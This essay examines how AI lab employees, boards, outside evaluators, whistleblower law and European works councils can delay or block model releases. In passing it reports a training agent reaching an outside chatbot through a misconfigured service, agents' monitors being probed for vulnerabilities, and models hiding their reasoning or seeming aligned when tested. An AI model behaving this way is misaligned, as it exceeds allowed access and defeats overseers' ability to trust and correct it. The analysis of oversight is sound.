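Individual employees make some of the later decisions. When OpenAI's coding agent attempts something that looks dangerous, an automatic reviewer can send the action back to the employee using the agent. OpenAI has also built a monitor for models that work for long periods, which can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if they decide it was a false alarm. Leaving the decision to the user is quick, and the user may understand the task better than anyone else. But the user also wants the task finished, which is a reason to decide that the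 alarm was false.

### How long people have to object

OpenAI released or updated major models about every three and a half weeks in autumn 2026. The dates below come from Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the GPT-6.2 system card. The dates in the last three rows are when OpenAI published its safety documents.

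| Date in 2026 | Model | Days since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, released in phases | – |
| 7 October | Update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 34 |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | 19 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 22 |

The average interval between model releases is 25 days, which is also the average wait at a single university committee that meets monthly and sends back a quarter of proposals. A staff body on that schedule would typically reach a decision on one model as the next was released.

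The average makes OpenAI look a little faster than it was, because these models differ in importance. The two releases of Astra, its most capable line, were 75 days apart. Still, short intervals seem normal enough for the company to plan around them. OpenAI's legal framework does not require it to update its safety report on a model if it plans to release a more capable one within a month.

A company can test one model while it launches another, so the time between releases does not show how long testing takes. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days, compared with months for earlier models. OpenAI's testing of Astra lasted at least several weeks. The company had already run internal evaluations when it told Axios on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It then gathered more evidence, confirmed the finding publicly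 on 1 September and began the release on 3 September. Astra was exceptionally dangerous, however, and OpenAI may test other models faster.

The last interval is the most relevant to staff. An employee who first learned on 1 September that Astra had crossed the threshold had two days to object before the first customers got it. Those closest to the tests presumably knew earlier. For staff to have a binding say, their deliberation would need to start the day the evidence reached the company, because the executives had probably decided by the time of the announcement.

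A government review may also take up some of the time. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have to deal with a voluntary federal review process. Its details are not public, so it is hard to know how long the review lasts or whether employees can contribute.

OpenAI has tried to save time by using automated tests. In its 2025 framework, it said it needed automated evaluations that suited "a faster cadence of model deployment". These tests can run every night and catch known dangers early. They are less useful for vague worries like those the GPT-4o testers had, because someone first has to work out what to measure.

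### From weeks to seconds

Once a model is running, the company may have only minutes to decide whether to intervene. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule for the most serious alerts, which suggest that a model has probably broken a critical security boundary. The monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

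Under the release procedure, a model normally goes ahead despite uncertain evidence if the chief executive accepts the risk, but under this rule, uncertainty after a serious alert is the reason to stop. The people who receive the alert are responsible for stopping and don't have to find an executive first. The rule covers only a narrow set of emergencies, and "expected to" is a little weaker than "must", but in those cases staff have more than an advisory role.

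An incident on 20 September 2026 shows how long such a decision can take. An agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot through a badly configured network service. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person started checking three minutes later. The company stopped the work after two and a half hours. If this alert was of the most serious kind, the teams far exceeded their 30-minute deadline.

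OpenAI has since described a central "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, without researchers having to build a stop function into each program. That is much faster than people acted in September, so any further improvement would have to come mostly from clearer rules about who may give the order and how sure they must be.

Anthropic has set itself a longer wait for a decision about internal use. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). This use, in which one model helps build the next, is particularly hard to undo. Fourteen days is enough to run existing tests and follow up some surprises.

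The wait would do more for staff if someone other than the chief executive could extend it. Otherwise, a researcher who finds a serious problem on day 13 can only hope that management agrees. Anthropic adopted the rule voluntarily and calls it an experiment, so it can also drop the rule at any time. Still, a fixed wait has an advantage over a general promise to be careful, because everyone knows in advance when it starts and ends, and employees will notice if the company doesn't keep to it.

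### Evaluators inside the company

In autumn 2026, both companies let outside evaluators work in-house. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

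OpenAI followed a month later with four organisations, which *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. The protocols also cover conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and how disputes are settled.

With such access, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* recounts this and notes that developers may overlook weaknesses that outsiders can see.

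Evaluators could also help staff who object to a launch. The company can't fire an evaluator as it could an employee, and evaluators may be able to confirm a researcher's worry without revealing who raised it. But nobody inside the company elects them, and because their job is to judge the evidence, they may disagree with the staff.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates the evaluators' power, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change what it does. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its evaluators the power to stop a release, and both companies could presumably end the access they have granted. The evaluators' main power is to publish, which works best if a critical report appears before the launch. Rein's three weeks of testing would have taken up most of the average gap between OpenAI's autumn releases, not counting the time to write a report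 or any delay the company requested.

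## What happened when boards, safety teams and staff tried to stop an AI company?

Before any of the current frameworks existed, OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve powerful models before either company released them. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with some users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval.

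Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the tests to Kevin Roose of The New York Times in June 2024. He said the safety board did nothing to stop a wider launch after it learned of them. Microsoft first denied that the tests had involved GPT-4, then acknowledged that some had and that the safety board had approved them only afterwards.

Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that OpenAI's directors found out by chance, when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and asked about India. Nobody had mentioned India in the meeting. Hagey also reported that Altman had told directors the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but when Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof, she found that it had approved only one.

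The tests were small and may have done little harm. But the safety board could only reject a model that someone submitted to it, and Microsoft skipped that step. Such a veto would be harder to bypass if engineers could not switch a model on for users until the board approved it.

### The directors who dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had much stronger powers. It ran the nonprofit that controlled the company and could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of its six members dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

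Investors and executives spent the weekend trying to reverse the decision. Microsoft offered the employees jobs, and by Monday more than 700 of about 770 had signed a letter threatening to move there unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, although he had voted to dismiss Altman. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

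A university board can legally create a degree that its biologists oppose, but it needs the biologists to teach it. OpenAI's directors had the same problem on a larger scale, because they would have been left with almost no staff.

These events don't clearly show whether a board can stop a dangerous model. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that a law firm's review had attributed them to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But trust and safety are hard to separate, because a board can't supervise safety if it can't rely on what the chief executive tells it about safety approvals.

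Employees had several reasons to side with Altman, including a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion and from which many of them stood to profit. The directors also weakened their own position by explaining so little. Research on procedural justice suggests that people judge a decision fairer when they hear the reasons for it, but the directors asked hundreds of people to accept a drastic decision based on one vague phrase. A fuller explanation might still have failed, but it would have given employees reasons to weigh against their loyalty and financial interest.

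### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. That July, Pranshu Verma, Nitasha Tiku and Cat Zakrzewski reported in The Washington Post that members of the safety team had felt pressured to finish a new testing procedure in about a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the test results. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the reporters. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

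The testers could write a report but couldn't postpone the launch. Nobody had to overrule them, because the deadline limited what they could find out. A rule letting staff block a launch after a bad test result would not have helped much here unless staff also controlled how long the tests lasted.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, resigned that same week and wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

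### Delays that executives chose

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic did hold back models, but executives made the decisions.

| Model | Reason the company gave | Length of the delay | What continued meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, August | Possible "Critical" hacking abilities | 27 days from the announcement to the first release | Testing, and some other model work |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in alignment tests | OpenAI never released it | The launch of GPT-6.1 Sol |
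| Anthropic's next model, November | Time to improve security and alignment | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research |

Staff may have influenced the first delay indirectly. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. The company had recently lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other senior people who had worked on safety or alignment. Axios does not give their reasons for leaving, so the departures are weak evidence that staff forced the pause. OpenAI said it had always intended to act if capabilities advanced faster than safety.

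GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of test results ending a planned release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). It was unreliable and often ignored instructions, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) also notes. But the cancellation hurt OpenAI less than it might have, because the company had another model to present at its developer conference on 29 September and released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. A model that ignores instructions is also a poor product, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to cancel it. A staff veto would matter more if safety researchers feared a model that customers wanted.

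Anthropic said in August that it would not need to pause if people followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model until January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

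In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate that six weeks without pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or roughly 5 to 7 percent of the delay. Presumably this is partly because other research continues. The delay will still have been worthwhile if Anthropic's engineers fix serious security weaknesses in those six weeks.

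Toner, the former OpenAI director, approved of the August pause and argued that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes. Such a pause is close to a delaying veto that lasts until stated conditions are met, except that an executive decides when they have been met. Freedman expected market pressure to affect how long such pauses last.

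### Google employees and Project Maven

Employees at Google won a larger concession in 2018 without any formal power. Early that year they learned that the company was helping with Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 of them signed a letter asking Google to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June, roughly three months after the news spread, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later it published a set of principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

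The signatories made up less than 5 percent of the workforce of Google's parent company, Alphabet. They did not need a majority, because the contract was worth little to Google compared with avoiding bad publicity and keeping its AI researchers. The protest changed what Google did but did not stop the project, which the Defense Department continued with other contractors.

Alphabet's written pledge on weapons lasted less than seven years. The company removed it in February 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article. The employees who won the pledge had no right to vote on removing it.

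### A letter to the government and a resignation

In July 2026, a thousand workers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies turned to the US government rather than their managers, signing a letter that called for regulation (Washenko, 2026, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*). The clear advantage over an internal protest is that a law could bind every developer, whereas staff who slow only one may simply help its rivals.

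The companies themselves signed a letter on "pacing the frontier" within about three weeks, but the government was less receptive. President Trump called the idea of a slowdown a "HOAX", according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026). In late September, technology executives signed a safety pledge with Trump, who called it "morally binding". The pledge was voluntary, so it was much weaker than the regulation the employees had asked for. It also followed a summer of security incidents, so the letter may have had little influence on it.

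Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had even less formal power. On 8 September 2026, after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, Coxon resigned and wrote seven posts on X accusing both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. About 100 million people saw the posts within two days, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

Several colleagues still at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Anthropic had by then dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

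Amodei responded within five days. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) quotes him as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree" and notes that he then published a plan to keep building. A manager can accept everything an objector says about the danger and still judge that going ahead is better than leaving the field to competitors. More evidence would not settle this disagreement, but a delaying veto would at least determine what happens to the model while the two sides argue.

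Anthropic announced its training delay 12 weeks after Coxon left. The resignation may have made the delay more likely, but Amodei had other reasons to slow down and did not attribute the delay to any particular event.

Resigning also hurts others who share the objector's view. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, which removes its most effective critics. Coxon reached a very large audience but could no longer object to the next model from inside the company. Brookings makes the related point that when people resign from AI companies, others take their place, often with similar ideas.

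### What scarce researchers can win

Researchers who stay can sometimes influence a company more than those who leave. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers who have repeatedly clashed with their companies' strategies. Competition for them has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep them.

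Researchers and other employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. The company recently supported an Illinois transparency bill and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

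OpenAI says its policies follow what it sees in its own technology. Sources close to the companies told Curi that executives were also reacting to a political backlash, and that they preferred to shape regulation once some of it looked inevitable. Both pressures pushed in the same direction as the researchers did, so it is hard to say how much the researchers achieved by themselves.

These gains concern donations and legislation, and none involved researchers stopping a model. An executive may find it easier to give way on a donation than on a launch, which brings in revenue and has a set date. A bill also takes months to pass, which gives employees time to organise.

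Their influence has annoyed some people in Washington. One source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company no longer led on policy, although a White House official called it an incredible partner. Curi writes that any deal between the companies and the government now also has to satisfy the top scientists. Those scientists are not elected, and other employees have no formal way to tell them what to ask for.

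### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Staff at Google DeepMind in London have tried to make this sort of leverage a permanent right. Their campaign began when Alphabet dropped its pledge on weapons, and they particularly object to contracts with the US and Israeli militaries. Fortune (2026) reported that by early May 2026 two unions, Unite and the Communication Workers Union, had asked Google to recognise them. Google declined on 20 May but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

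The talks did not satisfy the staff. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union called them an "administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents of the union. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that handles disputes over union recognition. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. The company would have to respect the result.

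More than six months had passed since the unions' first request, and no one had voted on anything. At OpenAI's pace in autumn 2026, a company could release seven models in that time. The comparison is a little unfair, because the staff are trying to create a permanent body, which they would only have to do once.

Winning the ballot might still give them little say over AI. The organisers told colleagues in an email that they wanted "a say in how AI is developed and deployed". *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that they also want a right to refuse certain work on ethical grounds, especially technology that would let armies automate killing. Management says the union could negotiate only about matters such as hours and holiday pay. British law largely supports this. A union that wins recognition through the committee gains the right to bargain over pay, hours and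 holidays, but over other subjects only if the employer agrees.

A right to refuse work would also differ from a veto. It would protect an engineer who did not want to build a targeting system, but the company could give the job to someone else. The right would stop a project only if nearly everyone with the necessary skills used it.

Turnout matters too. Steinhorn, whose newsletter is sympathetic to the union, reports that organisers hope that more than half of about 1,200 eligible staff will vote and that most of those will vote yes. Just over 300 yes votes would meet that target. Management could then question whether the union speaks for the office, as administrators do when few professors vote in a senate election.

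### What happens to people who speak up

Employees who object openly rely on their employer's tolerance. On 11 September 2026, Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy to be allowed to say so. On 1 October, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three researchers. The Wall Street Journal named them as Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all of whom had recently posted about AI safety.

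OpenAI said it fired the three researchers because they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told CBS News that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The researchers allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

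Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair, because the evidence is confidential. A developer needs to keep some secrets, but colleagues who had seen the three criticise OpenAI publicly may have become more cautious, whatever the real reason for the dismissals. Six weeks later, OpenAI announced its agreements with embedded assessors, which give employees an authorised way to talk to outside evaluators. An employee with a legitimate concern is much safer using a channel like that than deciding alone what to disclose.

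Contracts can silence employees even after they leave. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice within days. At Google DeepMind, Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned over military contracts, made public an employment agreement that bars staff from ever disparaging the company. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens of employees joined a discussion group about the clause.

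Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reported that Google says it does not hold former staff to the clause and that new recruits now sign different terms. Steinhorn writes that the company is now considering amending the old terms. Some of the clause may never have been enforceable, because British law voids any term that would prevent a worker from making a legally protected disclosure. Few researchers would want to pay a lawyer to find out whether it is enforceable, and one employee said it could "intimidate people" regardless.

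In a Movchan Agency survey, 82 percent of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54 percent had done so more than once (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). Asked why, 42 percent mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 percent mentioned fear of losing shares.

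The question covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", so the headline figure also counts people who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim. "AI workers" is also a broad term, and without knowing how many people responded and how the agency found them, readers can't tell whether the figure applies to people who build frontier models. The reasons people gave are more useful than the percentage. If many stay silent to protect their shares, a staff body would hear more from them through anonymous reports than in open meetings.

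### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate. The employees need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and inform officers and directors of reports at least once a quarter.

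The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which might leave out a pretraining researcher like Coxon. It also does not list journalists, social media or outside evaluators among the permitted recipients of disclosures. Other laws may protect some of those disclosures, but an employee would need legal advice to be sure.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive covers more people, including contractors and job applicants, and since August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. If a worker shows that they reported a breach and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove the two were unconnected. The directive can also protect someone who goes public, for example if they have reasonable grounds to believe the breach poses an imminent danger to the public interest.

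Its normal timetable is too slow for a launch. An employer has seven days to acknowledge an internal report, and then up to three months to tell the whistleblower what it has done. OpenAI released and withdrew its GPT-4o update in less than a week.

Both laws also work poorly for disagreements about judgement. If a chief executive hears a safety team's objection, follows the company's written procedure and launches anyway, there may be no breach to report. SB 53 could still protect a researcher who believed the danger was catastrophic, but it would not stop the launch. These laws make it safer to object, but a regulator, director or manager would have to act on the information to delay a launch.

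### When staff disagree with each other

In November 2026, Mills found differing opinions among people at Anthropic and OpenAI who worry about unreleased models. Some think the problems of control are fixable. Others want companies to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some would stop training new models altogether.

Part of the disagreement is about how much the evidence can show. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people could "trick us successfully", and many existing safety methods would then stop working. Sources also described internal models that hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher whom Wright quotes, warned in September that models increasingly notice when people are testing them and may seem aligned when they aren't. This would undermine a delaying veto that ends once a model passes a test. Staff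 who distrust the tests would want to keep the hold in place even if colleagues who trust them saw no reason to wait.

A vote does not necessarily settle a three-way disagreement. Suppose, as an invented example, that a staff body has three groups of equal size, with these preferences:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problems are fixable | Release after repairs | Internal use only | Stop training |
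| Keep models inside | Internal use only | Stop training | Release after repairs |
| Stop altogether | Stop training | Release after repairs | Internal use only |

The third group might rank internal use last because it would leave the most powerful models with a few companies and no public scrutiny. Two of the three groups then prefer release to internal use, two prefer internal use to stopping, and two prefer stopping to release. Political scientists call this a Condorcet cycle. Whichever option the body chooses, a two-thirds majority would prefer another.

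The order of the votes would decide the outcome. If the body voted first between release and internal use, then between the winner and stopping, it would stop training. If it voted first between internal use and stopping, then between the winner and release, it would release the model. A chair appointed by management could therefore get the result management preferred by choosing the order. Real preferences may not form such a cycle, and a cycle could not arise if the staff body had only two options, such as whether or not a particular model should wait another ten days.

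### Why informal pressure is unreliable

Staff pressure can work faster than almost any committee. OpenAI's employees reversed a chief executive's dismissal in five days, and another chief executive answered Coxon's posts publicly and at length in about the same time. But those were extraordinary events. Most of the doubts a review should catch are probably smaller, like the vague worry the GPT-4o testers had in 2025, and few people would threaten to resign over one of those.

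The people with the most leverage may not be the ones who know most about a danger. A company will work hard to keep a researcher who can improve its next model, but it can replace a contractor who tests for harmful answers. If the contractor finds the problem, someone the company values more has to take it up. A formal rule could give both the same right to pause a launch.

Even the most sought-after researchers may lose their leverage. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they want a union now, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable too. Liguori thinks AI companies couldn't withstand a strike, because their systems need continuous maintenance. If AI agents take over more of that maintenance, a strike will become less of a threat. A right written into a contract or a law would last longer than one that depends on workers being hard to replace, though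 an employer could still try to remove it when the contract is renewed.

Staff may also use their power to speed things up. The employees who brought Altman back were defending their company and its plans, and many were protecting the value of their shares. Anthropic's employees have had a similar interest since the company went public in November 2026. Suppose a month's delay would lower the share price by 5 percent. Voting for the delay would cost an employee with $4 million in shares $200,000, while voting against it would expose them to only a tiny part of any harm the model did to others.

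## What can works councils and unions block when an employer brings in AI?

Works councils in Germany and France can legally hold up an employer's plans for AI, even if their members would be easy to replace. German employers need the council's agreement to introduce some systems, while a French council can usually make the employer wait a month or two. These rights bind employers more firmly than anything staff at AI developers have won so far, but they exist to protect employees, not the public. American unions mostly have to win such rights contract by contract.

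### How a German council gets a joint decision

German employees elect their works council, and the Works Constitution Act sets out its powers. Suppose an insurer wants to give its clerks an AI assistant that drafts replies to customers. The clerks will log in with company accounts, and the system will record which drafts they accept or change.

The insurer must first tell the council about the plan "in due time" and hand over the documents. The Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation of the act specifically mentions "the use of artificial intelligence" here. The insurer must also discuss the effects on employees early enough for the council's objections to influence the plan.

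The council can then bring in an outside expert. It normally has to show that it needs one, but the act presumes the need whenever a council has to assess AI. The council and the employer still have to agree on the details. The employer pays, according to *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a guide for employers by the law firm Covington. So a council of insurance clerks can question the supplier's claims with help from someone who understands them.

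Under the rights described so far, the insurer could hear the council's views and go ahead anyway. But because the assistant records what each clerk does, the council has a much stronger right, called co-determination. The employer needs the council's agreement to introduce "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". A device counts as "designed" for monitoring if it is objectively suitable for it, whatever the employer intends, according to Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms. German courts have applied the rule to an Outlook calendar and an Excel spreadsheet.

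What the council can do depends on how the system affects employees:

| Effect of the AI system | The council's right | If the council objects |
|---|---|---|
| It changes how people work | Information and consultation | The employer can go ahead |
| It could record what individuals do | Joint decision | A conciliation committee decides |
| It applies new guidelines for hiring, transfers or dismissals | Joint decision | A conciliation committee decides |
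| It leads to a major reorganisation, such as mass redundancies | Negotiation, and a plan to compensate employees | The employer can reorganise, but the council can enforce the compensation plan |

The last row may be surprising, because a council can block software that counts keystrokes but can't permanently block a reorganisation that makes half the office redundant.

If the insurer switches the assistant on without the council's agreement, the council can ask a German labour court to stop it. According to Covington, courts can also suspend a system already in use, and may find that employees did not have to follow instructions based on it. By contrast, Canisius College could dismiss professors without its faculty committee's review.

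### Who breaks a deadlock

Neither the employer nor the works council can get its way by refusing to agree. Either can call on a conciliation committee, to which each side appoints the same number of members. If the two sides can't agree on an independent chair, the labour court appoints one.

If each side sends three people, those six vote first, without the chair. If they tie, they discuss the matter again and the chair joins the second vote. The committee's decision takes the place of the agreement the two sides couldn't reach, and it binds both. If one side refuses to appoint anyone or stays away, the chair and the members present decide without it. Either side has two weeks to challenge the decision in court on the grounds that the committee exceeded its powers.

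The committee has to weigh the interests of the business against those of the employees. It might let the insurer use the assistant but require it to delete individual records after 30 days. This is a joint decision with an override. The chair, who has the deciding vote, works for neither side, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no neutral chair.

The act requires the committee to proceed "without delay" but sets no deadline. If the two sides can't agree on a chair, a labour court judge has up to four weeks to decide, and the losing side can appeal. The act also allows the two sides to set up a standing committee, which would avoid this delay because its chair would be in place before any dispute began.

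Two other rules address problems that staff at AI developers have had. Employers may not penalise council members or hold back their careers because of their council work. Members must keep business secrets confidential, but they can discuss them with each other and before the conciliation committee, so a developer could show test results to a staff body without making them public. In return, the council may not organise a strike, its most obvious means of putting pressure on the employer.

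### Where the right ends

In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court had to decide whether to grant a group works council a temporary injunction that would make the employer block ChatGPT (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024). The employer, a global medical technology manufacturer, let staff use AI tools voluntarily through private accounts that they paid for themselves, and published guidelines on its intranet.

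The court refused, for reasons that Schulke and Papke, whose firm obtained the ruling, set out in *Germany*. The guidelines concerned how employees did their work, and co-determination covers only rules about their conduct. The employer couldn't monitor employees' private ChatGPT accounts. Browser records might show who had used ChatGPT, but the company and the council already had an agreement on browsers. The court also saw no concrete danger to anyone's health. The employer still had to inform and consult the council about AI, but a breach of those duties would not justify an injunction.

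The same chatbot can therefore require only consultation or a joint decision, depending on who owns the account. Schulke and Papke accept that company accounts would need to be assessed differently. The distinction makes sense as a rule about surveillance but is rather perverse as a rule about AI, because private accounts also give the employer less control over what confidential information employees type into them.

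This was one court's decision on an urgent application, and other courts may disagree, but it shows the limit of the right. A council at a medical technology company might worry that a chatbot's mistakes will end up in a product and hurt patients. That would be a good reason to object, but it would not give the council a right of co-determination over the decision.

Many German workplaces have no works council that could object. Only 7 percent of establishments have one, according to a study by the German Economic Institute, which is close to employers, reported in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Arbeitgeber*. These establishments are mostly large, so councils represent about a third of private-sector employees, down from half in 1996. Separate laws on staff councils cover public employers. Zöllner (2024) notes in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb* that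 the federal law lacks the clauses on AI, which some observers want legislators to add.

### France: a delay with an end date

In France, an employer with at least 50 employees must consult its works council, the *comité social et économique*, before introducing new technology. The council has one month to give its opinion, or two if it appoints an expert. A large company with several sites may have to wait three months if it needs expert reports at more than one level. These periods start when the employer supplies the necessary information.

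If the council says nothing by the deadline, French law treats its silence as a negative opinion, and the employer can go ahead just as it could after an explicit "no". Any staff body with a deadline will need a rule for silence, and this one works well because the council can't prolong the delay by refusing to answer and managers can't present its silence as approval. If the employer has withheld information, the council can ask a judge to order its release and, in difficult cases, to extend the deadline.

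This is a delaying veto for a fixed time, in the terms used earlier for degrees of voice. It gives the council less power than German co-determination does, but its timing is more predictable. An employer that starts consulting on 1 March can plan to proceed in April or May.

The veto depends on whether courts will enforce it. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre, near Paris, issued what Mondaq calls the first French ruling on AI in a workplace. The company had not consulted its works council about several AI applications it wanted to test. According to Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), the council asked for a consultation several times without success, so it sued. Management then opened a consultation, but the tools were already in use.

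The company argued, in effect, that it was only running a pilot. The court found that some of the tools had been in use for several months, which went beyond a simple experiment and amounted to a first implementation, according to the law firm CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*. The court suspended the project and imposed a fine. A one-month consultation at the start would presumably have taken less time than the lawsuit did.

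Later rulings have gone both ways:

| Court and date | What the employer introduced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nanterre, 14 February 2025 | Several AI applications in a pilot phase | Suspension |
| Créteil, 15 July 2025 | Generative AI at two press companies | Suspension |
| Nanterre, 29 January 2026 | An AI project at CS Group, a technology company | Order to consult |
| Paris, 10 February 2026 | Microsoft's Copilot 365 assistant | No consultation required |

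The Créteil case involved two subsidiaries of the publisher Infopro Digital. The court found that generative AI in the press was likely to affect employees' working conditions, according to the journalists' union SNJ's *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative*. The court was also the first to rely expressly on AI being a "new technology", according to CMS's *L'IA suspendue*. That test is simple, but it could cover almost any software update that includes a chatbot.

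The Paris court decided that Copilot 365, which helps employees with some of their tasks, was not an important enough project to require consultation (CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important*). In a later 2026 case, the court looked more at the effects of the tools than at the technology. CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA* says the reasoning in these cases is sometimes legally debatable and stretches certain concepts. CMS advises employers, but it is right about the uncertainty, since a company planning a rollout can't easily predict whether a judge will consider the effects large enough to require consultation.

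Judging a tool by its effects still seems the better approach, because a company can relabel it more easily than disguise what it does to people's jobs. But the effects may be unclear until employees have used the tool for a while. Mondaq's *Employers anticipate the need for prior consultation* reads the Nanterre ruling as requiring consultation only after the first concrete experiments, which would leave room for a short, genuine test. An AI developer could similarly let engineers try an unreleased model in isolation while a staff body considered wider use.

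### What American unions have won

American law gives unions less power to block new technology. A unionized employer must bargain over "terms and conditions of employment", which can include the effects of new technology. But the Supreme Court held in *First National Maintenance* (1981) that employers need not bargain over some decisions about the direction of the business. If bargaining reaches a genuine deadlock, the employer can generally impose its final offer. Only about 6 percent of private-sector employees belong to a union.

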